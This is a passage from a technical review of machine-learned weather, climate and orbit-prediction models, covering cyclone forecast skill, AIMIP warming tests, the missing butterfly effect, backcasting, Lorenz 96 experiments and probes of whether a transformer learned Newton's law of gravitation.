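Newer models forecast cyclones better when their training data include strong ones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues compared three learned ensembles with ECMWF's on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. For the 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, they used versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For the 53 storms from 2025, they used FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, and an operational version of GenCast, both trained further on operational analyses.

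They scored the predicted paths by turning the storm positions in each ensemble into a probability map and looking up the value at the storm's true position. They could do this only for storms that appeared in enough ensemble members.

| Learned ensemble | Storms scored | Share on which it beat ECMWF's ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 106 (2021–2023) | 58% |
| GenCast | 106 (2021–2023) | 68% |
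| GenCast, operational | 41 (2025) | 78% |
| FGN | 41 (2025) | about 90% |

Cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the grid in global simulations, so a global average could easily hide poor forecasts of them. However, the two operational models improved on ECMWF's CRPS by a larger percentage in the regions around cyclones than over the whole globe. This counts against the idea that learned models get their high average scores from ordinary weather and lose their lead in violent weather.

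The models' peak winds were still too weak, except towards the end of the forecasts, when many storms were dying out. ERA5 itself underestimates the winds in cyclones, and the models' storm intensities stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on analyses with stronger winds. Part of the bias may therefore come from the training data, much as a surrogate can inherit its solver's errors. Even the CRPS near cyclones did not reveal this bias. Among the models trained only on ERA5, GenCast had the better CRPS there, but FourCastNet 3 had the smaller error in peak wind for roughly the first six days.

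In other respects the storms looked realistic. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between peak wind and lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analyses. FGN's correlation was this close even though its training scores each variable and place separately. Rank correlation is a weaker test than the force balance that Sun and colleagues tested, because the ranking would be the same if all the winds were 20% too weak.

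These results do not contradict the deletion experiment, because strong cyclones, though rare, appeared throughout the decades of data used to train the newer models. Chalumeau and colleagues also included only storms that occurred, so their evaluation would not have penalized a model for predicting cyclones where none formed.

### Simulating a warmer climate

A warmer climate changes conditions everywhere at once, which leaves a model fewer similar cases from other places to learn from. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight learned models that simulate the atmosphere for decades. The models trained on ERA5 data from about 1979 to 2014. Each then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, given the historical sea surface temperatures and sea ice. No simulation can match the weather of individual days over such a long period, so the researchers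 scored averages, trends and variability. The last ten years were the test period.

The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input. Its concentration rises steadily, so a network could use it as a shortcut, identifying the year and reproducing memorised events such as a particular El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). Without it, the models had to infer the warming of the air from the warming of the sea.

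Most of the models had smaller average errors against ERA5 than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based climate model that was not trained on ERA5. They also reproduced the effects of El Niño well. They differed more on the warming trend, and far more in an experiment that made the sea surface uniformly 2 or 4 degrees warmer. There are no observations to check that experiment against, but physical theory and conventional models agree that the air over the sea should warm by about as much as the water, and that the land should warm more.

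| Learned models | Warming in the 2015–2024 test period | Response to a warmer sea surface |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | captured fairly well | close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | captured fairly well | general warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | underestimated | too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

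Cooling over land in response to a warmer ocean is implausible. The three models that predicted it are the same three that underestimated the recent warming, so the historical trend was a useful warning sign in this comparison. But the trend did not distinguish between the two groups that captured it, and eight models from six teams are a small sample.

The failures do not all come from replacing physics with learning. NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for the large-scale motion of the air with learned components, gave a plausible response, but so did DLESyM, which is entirely a neural network. Technical choices may also have mattered. Sea surface temperature has no value over land, and several teams filled the gap with a constant that they left unchanged when the sea became warmer. A network might respond to the unusual contrast this creates between land and sea. This cannot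 fully explain the failures, because ACE2.1-ERA5 predicted cooling over land even though it needed no such filling, and ArchesWeather used a constant but did not predict that cooling.

An earlier version of ACE2.1-ERA5, which took carbon dioxide as an input, reproduced the historical warming. The new version did not, and Henn and colleagues think this is probably because it lacks that input. The earlier success is hard to interpret because carbon dioxide and temperature rose together throughout the training period. A network could reproduce the trend either by learning how the gas traps heat or by using its concentration as an index of the date.

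Short-range forecasts constrain a model's response to warming even less. A forecast for a few days ahead starts from an atmosphere that already contains all the warming to date, whereas a climate simulation has to generate the warming itself. The trend is also far smaller than typical forecast errors. At 0.2 degrees per decade, the planet warms by about 0.00001 degrees in six hours, while a forecast error of 0.1 degrees over the same interval would be excellent. Leaving out the warming trend would therefore barely raise a network's training loss or RMSE, but its simulation would be 0.8 degrees too cold after 40 years.

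The records contain only one history, in which greenhouse gases, sea temperatures and the date all changed together, so better weather forecasts would not remove the ambiguity. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes two minimum requirements for learned climate models. The model must include the causes of climate change explicitly enough for researchers to vary each one independently, and developers must test it on extremes and on climates outside the observed range.

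## Weather models without the butterfly effect

Learned weather models differ from physics-based ones even in ordinary weather, not only in unfamiliar conditions such as record-breaking events or a warmer sea. A tiny change in the starting state grows far too slowly in most learned models, and this may be one reason their forecasts are so accurate.

### Two kinds of sensitivity

People often use "butterfly effect" to describe any chaotic system in which small errors grow exponentially. Such a system need not have a fixed forecasting limit. If errors double every day, making the starting error a thousand times smaller adds about ten days of useful forecast, and reducing it by another factor of a thousand adds about ten more.

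In its strict sense, the term describes a stronger effect in systems with motions of many sizes. Small eddies and clouds change faster than large weather systems, so errors that start among them grow faster. Suppose an error takes a time $T$ to spread from medium-sized eddies to the largest weather systems, $T/2$ to reach the medium-sized eddies from eddies half as large, and so on. The total time is

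$$T+\frac{T}{2}+\frac{T}{4}+\dots<2T$$

however small the eddies in which the error starts. If $T$ is a week, no improvement in the starting state short of perfection allows a useful forecast beyond two weeks. The exact halving is a simplification, but in 1969 Edward Lorenz obtained a limit of about two weeks from a simplified model of turbulence.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe three stages of error growth in the atmosphere. Tiny errors first grow in rain clouds, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two simulations that started out nearly identical no longer match. The differences then spread outwards through gravity waves and the air flowing out of cloud tops. Finally, they grow in the large weather systems, doubling about once a day. The errors in today's forecasts are large enough to start in the last stage,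 so an ordinary forecast hardly tests how a model handles the first two.

### Tiny disturbances in six AI models

A test of the butterfly effect therefore needs much smaller errors. Selz and Craig (2023) ran such a test on Pangu-Weather in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* and found that the errors did not grow quickly at first. Three years later they repeated it with Pangu-Weather and five other models: Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. They used ICON, the German Weather Service's physics-based forecasting model, as the reference.

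Each ensemble had five members and started on 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. Selz and Craig took realistic differences between starting states from ECMWF and shrank them to 0.1% of their size. They then measured how far the winds in the members diverged, about nine kilometres above the ground, by the difference kinetic energy:

$$\text{DKE}=\operatorname{var}(u)+\operatorname{var}(v)$$

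Here $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward winds, and the variance is across ensemble members. In ICON's most detailed version, with a grid spacing of 2.5 kilometres, this quantity grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours.

The AI models fell into two groups, and some switched groups when run on an ordinary processor (CPU) instead of a graphics processor (GPU).

| Property | ICON | Pangu-Weather, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a CPU | GraphCast, GenCast; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on a GPU |
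|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | very fast | slow, or a slight decrease | faster, to varying degrees |
| Where the differences grow | in areas of rain | where ordinary forecast errors grow | scattered like noise |
| Size of the dominant differences after 12 hours | smallest the model resolves | larger than at the start | partly shifted to small sizes |
| Share of growth due to diverging winds | over 50% | 30–40% | varies, but below 50% |
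| Limit on useful forecasts | 12–13 days | none | 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

The fast growth in the last column came from numerical noise. GPUs often calculate with fewer digits, and the rounding errors can exceed the tiny disturbances. On a CPU, the fast growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and the differences in GraphCast shrank to about a fifth of their size. A researcher who looked only at the growth rate could have mistaken this noise for a butterfly effect.

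AI forecasts are smoother than their grid spacing suggests, but this is not enough to explain the slow error growth. Selz and Craig also ran ICON with a grid spacing of 80 kilometres, where its winds were about as smooth as those of most of the AI models, and it still showed the butterfly effect. However, the comparison covers a single starting date and uses another model as the truth.

Selz and Craig suspect that the butterfly effect is missing because of the training data. The errors in analyses and reanalyses are about a thousand times as large as the disturbances in their test, so the data contain no examples of how such tiny differences grow. Training on average error also rewards a network for giving similar forecasts from similar states.

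### Ensembles and energy

GenCast and other probabilistic models use random numbers to generate their own spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM-ENS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The comparison used 50 members per model, five-day forecasts and the same starting date as Selz and Craig.

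At wavelengths of 4,000 kilometres and more, the spread of all four learned models grew realistically. At 400 kilometres, the ECMWF ensemble and three of the learned models started with the maximum possible spread, so it could not grow further. NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of that maximum, but its spread did not grow as expected. Chen and colleagues conclude that learned models struggle to reproduce fast initial growth, but at this wavelength their experiment tests only one of the four.

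They also examined how energy moves between scales. In large-scale atmospheric flow, energy passes on balance from smaller motions to larger ones. If $\text{KE}(n,\tau)$ is the energy after time $\tau$ in motions with $n$ waves around the globe, the change since the start is

$$\Delta\text{KE}(n,\tau)=\text{KE}(n,\tau)-\text{KE}(n,0)$$

After 108 hours, the ECMWF ensemble had lost energy at small scales and gained it at the largest. NeuralGCM-ENS, which has a conventional solver for the large-scale flow, did roughly the same. GenCast and AIFS-ENS gained energy at small scales, perhaps because they use random noise that is unrelated from one point to the next. FourCastNet 3's change in small-scale energy fluctuated around zero. Yet GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3 had a realistic amount of energy at each scale, while NeuralGCM-ENS had too little at wavelengths below about 600 kilometres.

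The change in energy measures energy transfer only indirectly, because friction also removes energy from small motions. The ECMWF ensemble starts with added small-scale disturbances, and part of its energy loss may come from these disturbances dying out.

### Idealised tests

The results are more favourable for larger and slower processes. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather four problems with well-known outcomes. They started from the average weather of a season, a state smoother than any in the training data. Since the model would normally move away from this average, they subtracted that drift at every step:

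$$x_{t+1}=N(x_t)-\left[N(\bar x)-\bar x\right]+f$$

Here $N$ is the network, $\bar x$ is the seasonal average, and $f$ is an optional steady push, such as heating. Without a push or a disturbance, the state stays at $\bar x$, so any change must come from what the researchers added.

They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents this. Instead, its effects spread at realistic speeds:

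- Weak, steady heating near the equator produced the wind pattern that theory predicts around it, and waves that travelled into higher latitudes over 20 days.
- A trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific produced surface storms and a train of waves downstream. In summer conditions the storms were much weaker.
- Seeds of Atlantic hurricanes strengthened only if their central pressure was at least about 5 hectopascals below average. When the researchers removed all water vapour, a seed that had grown rapidly now decayed.
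- When they lowered a pressure surface by 100 metres without adding any wind, air first flowed towards the low. The Earth's rotation then turned the wind clockwise, and after six hours it blew almost along the contours. The low had meanwhile filled to 58 metres.

The last problem and the dry hurricane are the most informative tests, because real weather hardly ever contains a pressure low without wind or an atmosphere without moisture. A model could handle ordinary storms and hurricane seeds because they resemble the many examples in its training data. Hakim and Masanam judged the results qualitatively and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model.

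*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a similar test for ocean waves, in which the model started from an artificial wave field far outside the training data. Long swells crossed the ocean basins as expected, and the wind generated new waves.

Later work also found large differences between models. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four models perfect values of one variable, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast. In a physically consistent model, this should improve the other variables too. In the two foundation models, Aurora and Prithvi WxC, the correction carried over sensibly to the other variables even in the tropics, where meteorologists had long assumed that this mostly fails. FourCastNet and GraphCast behaved differently.

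A model that responds correctly to a disturbance can still lose physical consistency in ordinary forecasts. Away from the equator, large-scale winds nearly balance the pressure differences. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) reports that Pangu-Weather's winds and pressure fields became less consistent with each other as the forecast went on.

### Predicting the past

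The idealised tests suggest that Pangu-Weather has learned some atmospheric dynamics. But a network might also learn weather as a sequence of images, which it could predict as easily backwards as forwards. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather, which they call backcasting. They kept the architecture and data the same and swapped the input and target.

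A solver cannot recover an earlier state of the atmosphere by running the equations backwards. Friction, mixing and heat conduction smooth out small differences, so reversing the equations magnifies them. Over a time $t$, heat conduction shrinks a ripple of wavenumber $k$ by the factor $e^{-\kappa k^2t}$, where $\kappa$ measures how well the material conducts. If a ripple's amplitude halves every hour, then in reverse it doubles every hour, and a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ reaches size 1 after about 53 hours. For a ripple with a tenth of the wavelength, this takes about half an hour.

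Yet the backcasts were skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts. A prediction counts as skilful while its anomaly correlation is above 0.6. This score compares predicted and actual departures from the normal weather for the date. Networks trained on output from PlaSim, a simple physics-based climate model, could also backcast.

The network can backcast without breaking the second law of thermodynamics because it estimates which earlier state usually precedes the present one, rather than running the atmosphere in reverse. The copying rule that Zhang and Gilpin tested on chaotic systems could do the same by copying the values before the match instead of those after it. Backcasting skill is therefore evidence that a network has not learned to integrate the full equations.

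The networks still predicted the future better than the past, so they reproduced the difference between the two directions of time to some extent. Forecasts of high-level winds stayed skilful 1.9 times as long as backcasts in the tropics, but only about 1.4 times as long at middle latitudes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expected such a difference, because rain and heating make the tropical atmosphere less reversible.

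### Twelve networks and one small system

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the backcasting skill, the missing butterfly effect and the accurate forecasts all to the coarse-graining of the training data, which leaves out small motions, fast changes or some of the variables. Weather data are always coarse-grained, so the researchers used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, where they could control what was missing.

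The system has eight slow variables $X_i$, which stand for large-scale weather. Each is coupled to 32 fast variables $Y_{i,j}$, which stand for small-scale processes such as clouds. With the settings they used, the equations are

$$\frac{dX_i}{dt}=20-X_i-\sum_{j=1}^{32}Y_{i,j}+(X_{i+1}-X_{i-2})\,X_{i-1}$$

$$\frac{dY_{i,j}}{dt}=-100\,Y_{i,j+1}(Y_{i,j+2}-Y_{i,j-1})-10\,Y_{i,j}+X_i$$

The product terms move energy between neighbouring variables. The terms $-X_i$ and $-10\,Y_{i,j}$ act as friction, which is ten times as strong for the fast variables. One unit of time conventionally corresponds to five days of weather.

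The experiment trained twelve networks with the same hidden layers and squared-error loss. Each network took either the slow variables alone or all 264 variables as input, at intervals of one, five or ten solver steps, and predicted either forwards or backwards in time. Ten solver steps correspond to six hours.

Like the AI weather models, networks trained on slow variables at the longest interval forecast accurately, could backcast, and magnified small and large disturbances at the same rate. When networks were trained on all the variables at the shortest interval, their backcasts blew up and tiny disturbances grew very fast, as in the true system. But their forecast error for the slow variables after 4.5 days was about seven times that of the first networks.

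The growth rates fit this explanation. A very small error in the slow variables grows by a factor of 2.7 in about 5.5 hours in the true system, in 4.5 hours in the network with complete data, and in 43 hours in the network with the coarsest data.

Like the PlaSim data, these data contained no observational errors. PlaSim itself shows the butterfly effect, but the networks trained on its output do not. Errors in weather analyses therefore cannot be the only cause of the missing effect. Training on squared error does not always remove the effect either, since all twelve networks were trained that way.

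The evidence that complete data make forecasts worse is weaker, because much of the difference was there from the start. This table shows the forecast error in the slow variables after a single network step.

| Training data | Step of 1 solver step | 5 solver steps | 10 solver steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow variables only | 0.0056 | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| Slow and fast variables | 0.038 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

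For steps of the same length, the networks with complete data were six to seven times less accurate than the others after one step. Missing information cannot explain this, because a perfect network with complete data would make no error. Their task was harder, since they had to predict 264 variables with the same hidden layers. If all the variables count equally in the loss, the slow ones make up only 3% of it. A larger network, or a loss that gives more weight to the slow variables, might close part of the gap. Faster error growth probably also widens the gap, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

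### Pangu-Weather with shorter steps

Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its developers intended the 24-hour network to cover most of a forecast and the others to fill in the hours between. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own, without retraining it.

With 24-hour steps, tiny disturbances grew slowly and forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, tiny disturbances grew much faster than large ones, first at the smallest scales and then at larger scales, much as in ICON, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days.

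The 1-hour network also takes 24 times as many steps, which could explain much of the lost skill without any butterfly effect. Its skill lasted for 48 steps, compared with about nine for the 24-hour network. Over a day, equally large hourly errors add up to about five times the error of one step if they are independent, and 24 times if they all point the same way. Even before any amplification, the 1-hour network's one-step error must therefore be between a fifth and a twenty-fourth of the 24-hour network's for the two to be equally accurate after a day.

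An error that all ensemble members share cancels in the differences between them, so the spread does not simply measure accumulated forecast error. However, any unphysical sensitivity to disturbances builds up with repeated steps. If a network wrongly magnifies differences by 10% per step, they are 10% too large after one step and nearly ten times too large after 24.

The Lorenz 96 experiments are a partial control for step length. Networks trained on slow variables alone magnified small errors at nearly the same rate with the shortest step as with the longest, so taking ten times as many steps did not by itself produce fast growth. NeuralGCM also advances in 1-hour steps, and it showed no fast growth when run on a CPU. Its grid is coarser than Pangu-Weather's, and unlike Pangu-Weather it was trained on five-day rollouts, which would penalise excess sensitivity.

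Some of the growth in the 1-hour network looks unphysical. The spread at the smallest scales exceeded the maximum that physics allows. The forecasts became unstable near the poles, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues left those regions out of their main comparison. One of Selz and Craig's criteria is that early growth should be fastest where it rains, and the network did not always meet it. A run without a disturbance produced no spread, so random processor noise did not cause the spread in the other runs. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim that it is the real effect.

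One could test how much the step count matters by training a 1-hour network on rollouts until its error after a day matched the 24-hour network's. If tiny disturbances still grew quickly and skill still fell, the case for a trade-off between physical behaviour and accuracy would be much stronger.

### Defect or benefit

Selz and Craig regard the missing butterfly effect as a physical failure, but see no sign that it harms everyday forecasts. Selz and others had earlier estimated that fast small-scale error growth dominates only when errors in the starting state are about a tenth of their present size. Heavy thunderstorms over a continent may be one exception, because their small-scale errors can sometimes spoil forecasts far downstream.

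Hassanzadeh and colleagues see the missing butterfly effect as part of the reason the forecasts are good. Conventional models represent clouds smaller than their grid with approximate formulas, which are a leading source of uncertainty. A network can instead learn from data how such clouds affect large-scale weather on average, without simulating them and without their fast error growth. Weather modellers have left out physics before, and many models exclude sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather. But the researchers acknowledge that small, fast motions matter much more than sound waves.

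Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, go further and suggest that the real atmosphere may be less sensitive to small-scale errors than meteorologists believe. They repeatedly adjusted GraphCast's starting states to bring its forecasts closer to the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the squared error after ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set with longer adjustment, the forecasts stayed above the usual skill threshold for 27.5 days. They argue that, on the standard view, no starting state should give a skilful forecast for that long.

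One objection to this argument is that the adjusted states contain information about the future, which a forecaster does not have. They may also compensate for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

Their follow-up supports the second objection. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and made small changes to GraphCast's weights, which improved the forecasts about as much as changing the starting state had. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also helped Pangu-Weather. This reduced the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. A long match with past weather therefore does not show that the original starting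 state caused the forecast error, and it is weak evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is.

The lack of a butterfly effect seems harmless, and may be useful, for forecasts of large-scale weather a few days ahead. Selz and Craig advise using conventional models to study the limits of prediction, because most of the AI models without numerical noise would imply that better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are also concerned about forecasts several weeks ahead, which need a realistic ensemble spread, and about climate simulations. Developers often train climate networks on daily averages or on grids of about 100 kilometres, which may remove processes that affect how the climate responds to warming.

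Restoring the butterfly effect may be difficult. Selz and Craig suggest training a probabilistic model on physics-based ensembles that start from tiny disturbances. They expect the model to reproduce the effect only for disturbances of the size used in training, and to be of little use for practical forecasting.

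## Orbit predictors tested for Newton's law of gravitation

No short formula states what a network should have learned about the atmosphere. For a planet and its star there is one. Newton's law gives the force between them as

$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ is the planet's mass, $m_2$ the star's mass, $r$ the distance between them and $G$ a constant. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler had described the orbits of planets as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predict positions very accurately but contain no forces, so they are no help with a falling stone or the tides. A network trained only on positions could forecast by either route, and its forecast error would not show which one it took.

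### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and treated every bin as a token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. Half the sequences recorded the positions every week and the other half every six months. The training set had 20 billion tokens.

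The transformer was excellent at forecasting orbits in new solar systems, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. That number alone means little, because orbits are smooth. The published errors imply that a persistence forecast, which simply repeats the last known position, would already reach about 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than persistence's one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller after 100 steps.

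### The inductive bias probe

A learning method's inductive bias is its preference for some rules over others when the data allow several, and every learning method has one. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules that depend only on the physical state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Suppose one sequence shows a planet every week and another shows it every six months, and both end with the planet at the same position and velocity. Any question about the final state has the same answer for both sequences.

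For one planet the state consists of six numbers. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose a weighted sum of the six numbers at random, with a preference for sums that keep different states apart.
2. Compute this sum for one point in each of 100 sequences, which gives a small dataset of 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the transformer to predict the sum from the sequence.
4. Repeat with new weighted sums until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
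5. Have all the copies make predictions for the same new inputs, and measure how far apart the predictions for each pair of inputs are.
6. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state instead of the sequence, and compare the two.

If $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$, the similarity of inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ is

$$\hat I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb E_D\left[\left(\hat m_D(x_i)-\hat m_D(x_j)\right)^2\right]$$

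The score is 0 if all copies give the two inputs the same answer, and negative otherwise. The test checks whether the transformer and the oracle treat the same inputs alike. It does not require any single prediction to be correct, because 100 examples are consistent with many rules. The transformer did not match the oracle, and often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

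Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on simpler problems with a finite number of states. In one, a counter moves left or right along five squares, and the network is given only the moves. The transformer always predicted a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end on the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, where 1 is perfect. The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

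In the board game Othello, the failure can be partly explained by the training task. The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both, and a network can predict legal moves without distinguishing such boards.

A low score on this probe is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores also learned to answer new questions about the Othello board better, such as which player has more pieces. They combine the two scores into a ratio, the first divided by one minus the second, and report only the absolute values of its correlations with performance. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published tables gives the same sizes, 0.48 to 0.96, but all are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio were less accurate. For the transformer, pretraining lowered the ratio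 from 4.5 to 1.9 and raised accuracy on the piece count from 75% to 96%. So a network can do badly on the probe and still have learned much that is useful for new tasks.

### Asking for the force

In a second, more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data. Its predictions were inaccurate in both magnitude and direction. An oracle given the true state and the same training data predicted the forces well.

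They then fine-tuned the transformer on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could combine the two masses and the distance by addition, multiplication, inversion, exponentials, sines and cosines, in formulas of limited length. From the oracle's predictions it recovered Newton's law every time. From the transformer's predictions it returned a different formula for each of five samples:

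| Sample | Formula for the force | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\dfrac{1.45+\sin(1/s)}{m_2+1/r}$, where $s$ is the sine of $r-0.24$ | mostly weaker for heavier stars |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | practically constant |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | independent of distance |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ | swings between attraction and repulsion |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | independent of distance |

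The transformer's predictions clearly do not follow Newton's law, but the formulas fitted to them are poor evidence of what they follow instead. Vafa and colleagues conclude from the formulas that the transformer behaves as if it built a separate law for each sample. According to their appendix, however, the five samples are random selections of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. One network computes one function, so the differences between the formulas must come from the search, which found no simple pattern to fit. For example, the planets' masses are at most a thousandth of the Sun's, so if $m_1$ is in solar masses, the second formula equals 0.54 for every planet.

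The oracle is also an odd standard, because it passes the symbolic regression test without containing a law of gravitation. It averages the forces of the two labelled states most similar to the present one, much like the nearest-neighbour methods that did well on narrow fluid benchmarks. Symbolic regression can therefore show that predictions agree with a law, but not that the predictor contains it.

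The oracle is a lookup that needs no training, so it also avoided a problem that the transformer had. The simulated forces span a factor of about two billion, because planet masses vary by a factor of 10,000, star masses by 10, and squared distances by about 20,000. The transformer was trained on squared error, which under these conditions depends almost entirely on a few heavy planets close to their stars. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a similar network that receives the true state, or use the logarithm of the force as the target.

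### Whether a path reveals the planet's mass

The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path is not affected by it. By Newton's second law, the force equals the planet's mass times its acceleration, so

$$m_1\ddot{\mathbf r}=-\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf r\quad\Rightarrow\quad\ddot{\mathbf r}=-\frac{G\,m_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf r$$

The planet's mass cancels out of its equation of motion, so a planet a thousand times as heavy would follow the same orbit, apart from its pull on the star and on the other planets. The simulations left out the pull between planets, and the stars hardly moved, so the planet's mass cannot be worked out from the sequence. The star's mass can still be worked out from the size and period of an orbit.

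How much this matters can be calculated. Vafa and colleagues drew each planet's mass independently of its orbit, from 0.0000001 to 0.001 solar masses, with every power of ten equally likely. A forecaster who sees only the path can do no better than assume the average mass. The correlation $\rho$ between such forecasts and the true forces cannot exceed

$$\rho\le\frac{\overline{m_1}}{\sqrt{\overline{m_1^2}}}\approx 0.47$$

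where the bars denote averages over planets. Even Newton could not have beaten this without being told the masses, and the oracle was told them.

The appendix shows that the researchers anticipated part of the problem. They added two labelled points from each test system to the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance changed between those points and the ones to be predicted. One known force is then enough to calculate all the others on the same orbit:

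$$F(t)=F(t_1)\,\frac{r(t_1)^2}{r(t)^2}$$

However, the transformer's input did not include the known forces, so the test measured its memory as well as its grasp of physics. The transformer would have had to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 test systems in its weights during fine-tuning, and then recognise each system by its path.

Missing masses do not explain all of the failure. A network that had Newton's law but not the planet's mass would predict, on average, a force proportional to $m_2/r^2$. Symbolic regression should have found that formula, but it did not. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers also divided the forces on each planet by the largest force on that planet, which removes both masses. For a nearly circular orbit, the correct force vector then has almost constant length and points at the Sun. The transformer failed at this too, although the task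 requires little more than the planet's position.

Vafa and colleagues ran a further check with 10 million systems of two bodies of similar mass, in which both bodies move. In these systems, the masses can be worked out from the path. The heavier body stays closer to the common centre of mass, which gives the ratio of the masses, and the size and period of the orbit give their sum. The probe score was again poor, and symbolic regression returned $F\propto m_1/e^r$. This check is the best answer to the objection about mass, but its weekly sequences contain little information about the masses. The masses were at most a hundredth of the Sun's and the range of distances was the same as before, so two typical bodies 20 astronomical units apart would move relative to each other by only about a fifth of a bin per week. The six-month sequences contain much more information about the masses.

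In a smaller experiment, three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received 450 positions of a planet and the forces at 10 of them, labelled only as "outcomes". A single constant divided by the squared distance would have fitted all the forces, but most of the models' predictions were poor. The test covered five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025, so it does not show how current models would perform.

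### Coordinates as tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the transformer's design. Each of the 7,000 bins has its own list of 768 numbers. These numbers are random before training, so nothing initially marks bin 3,000 as a neighbour of bin 3,001, and the network has to learn the layout of space from the data.

To see how well it had done so, they used a linear probe, which tries to read a quantity $q$ from a network's internal numbers $h$ as a weighted sum:

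$$\hat q=w\cdot h+b$$

The researcher fits only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and leaves the network unchanged. The best weighted sum reached an $R^2$ of 0.86 for the coordinates in the published transformer. If the bins count equally, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 astronomical units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit in the coordinates that the probe recovered, it appeared as a blurred cloud.

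Liu and colleagues overstate the problem when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity because the force depends on distance. A network that forecasts positions as accurately as this one must distinguish between bins that are much less than 11 astronomical units apart, even though a weighted sum of the initial numbers cannot recover all of that information. They acknowledge that the network could store the map in a nonlinear form. A poor linear map may still make it harder to learn a new task from a few examples, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

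In experiments with simple sine waves, the quality of the map depended on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Adding data helped less when the dataset was already very large, and reducing the number of bins from 7,000 to 128 helped far more. But using fewer bins makes each one wider, which limits the precision of the forecast.

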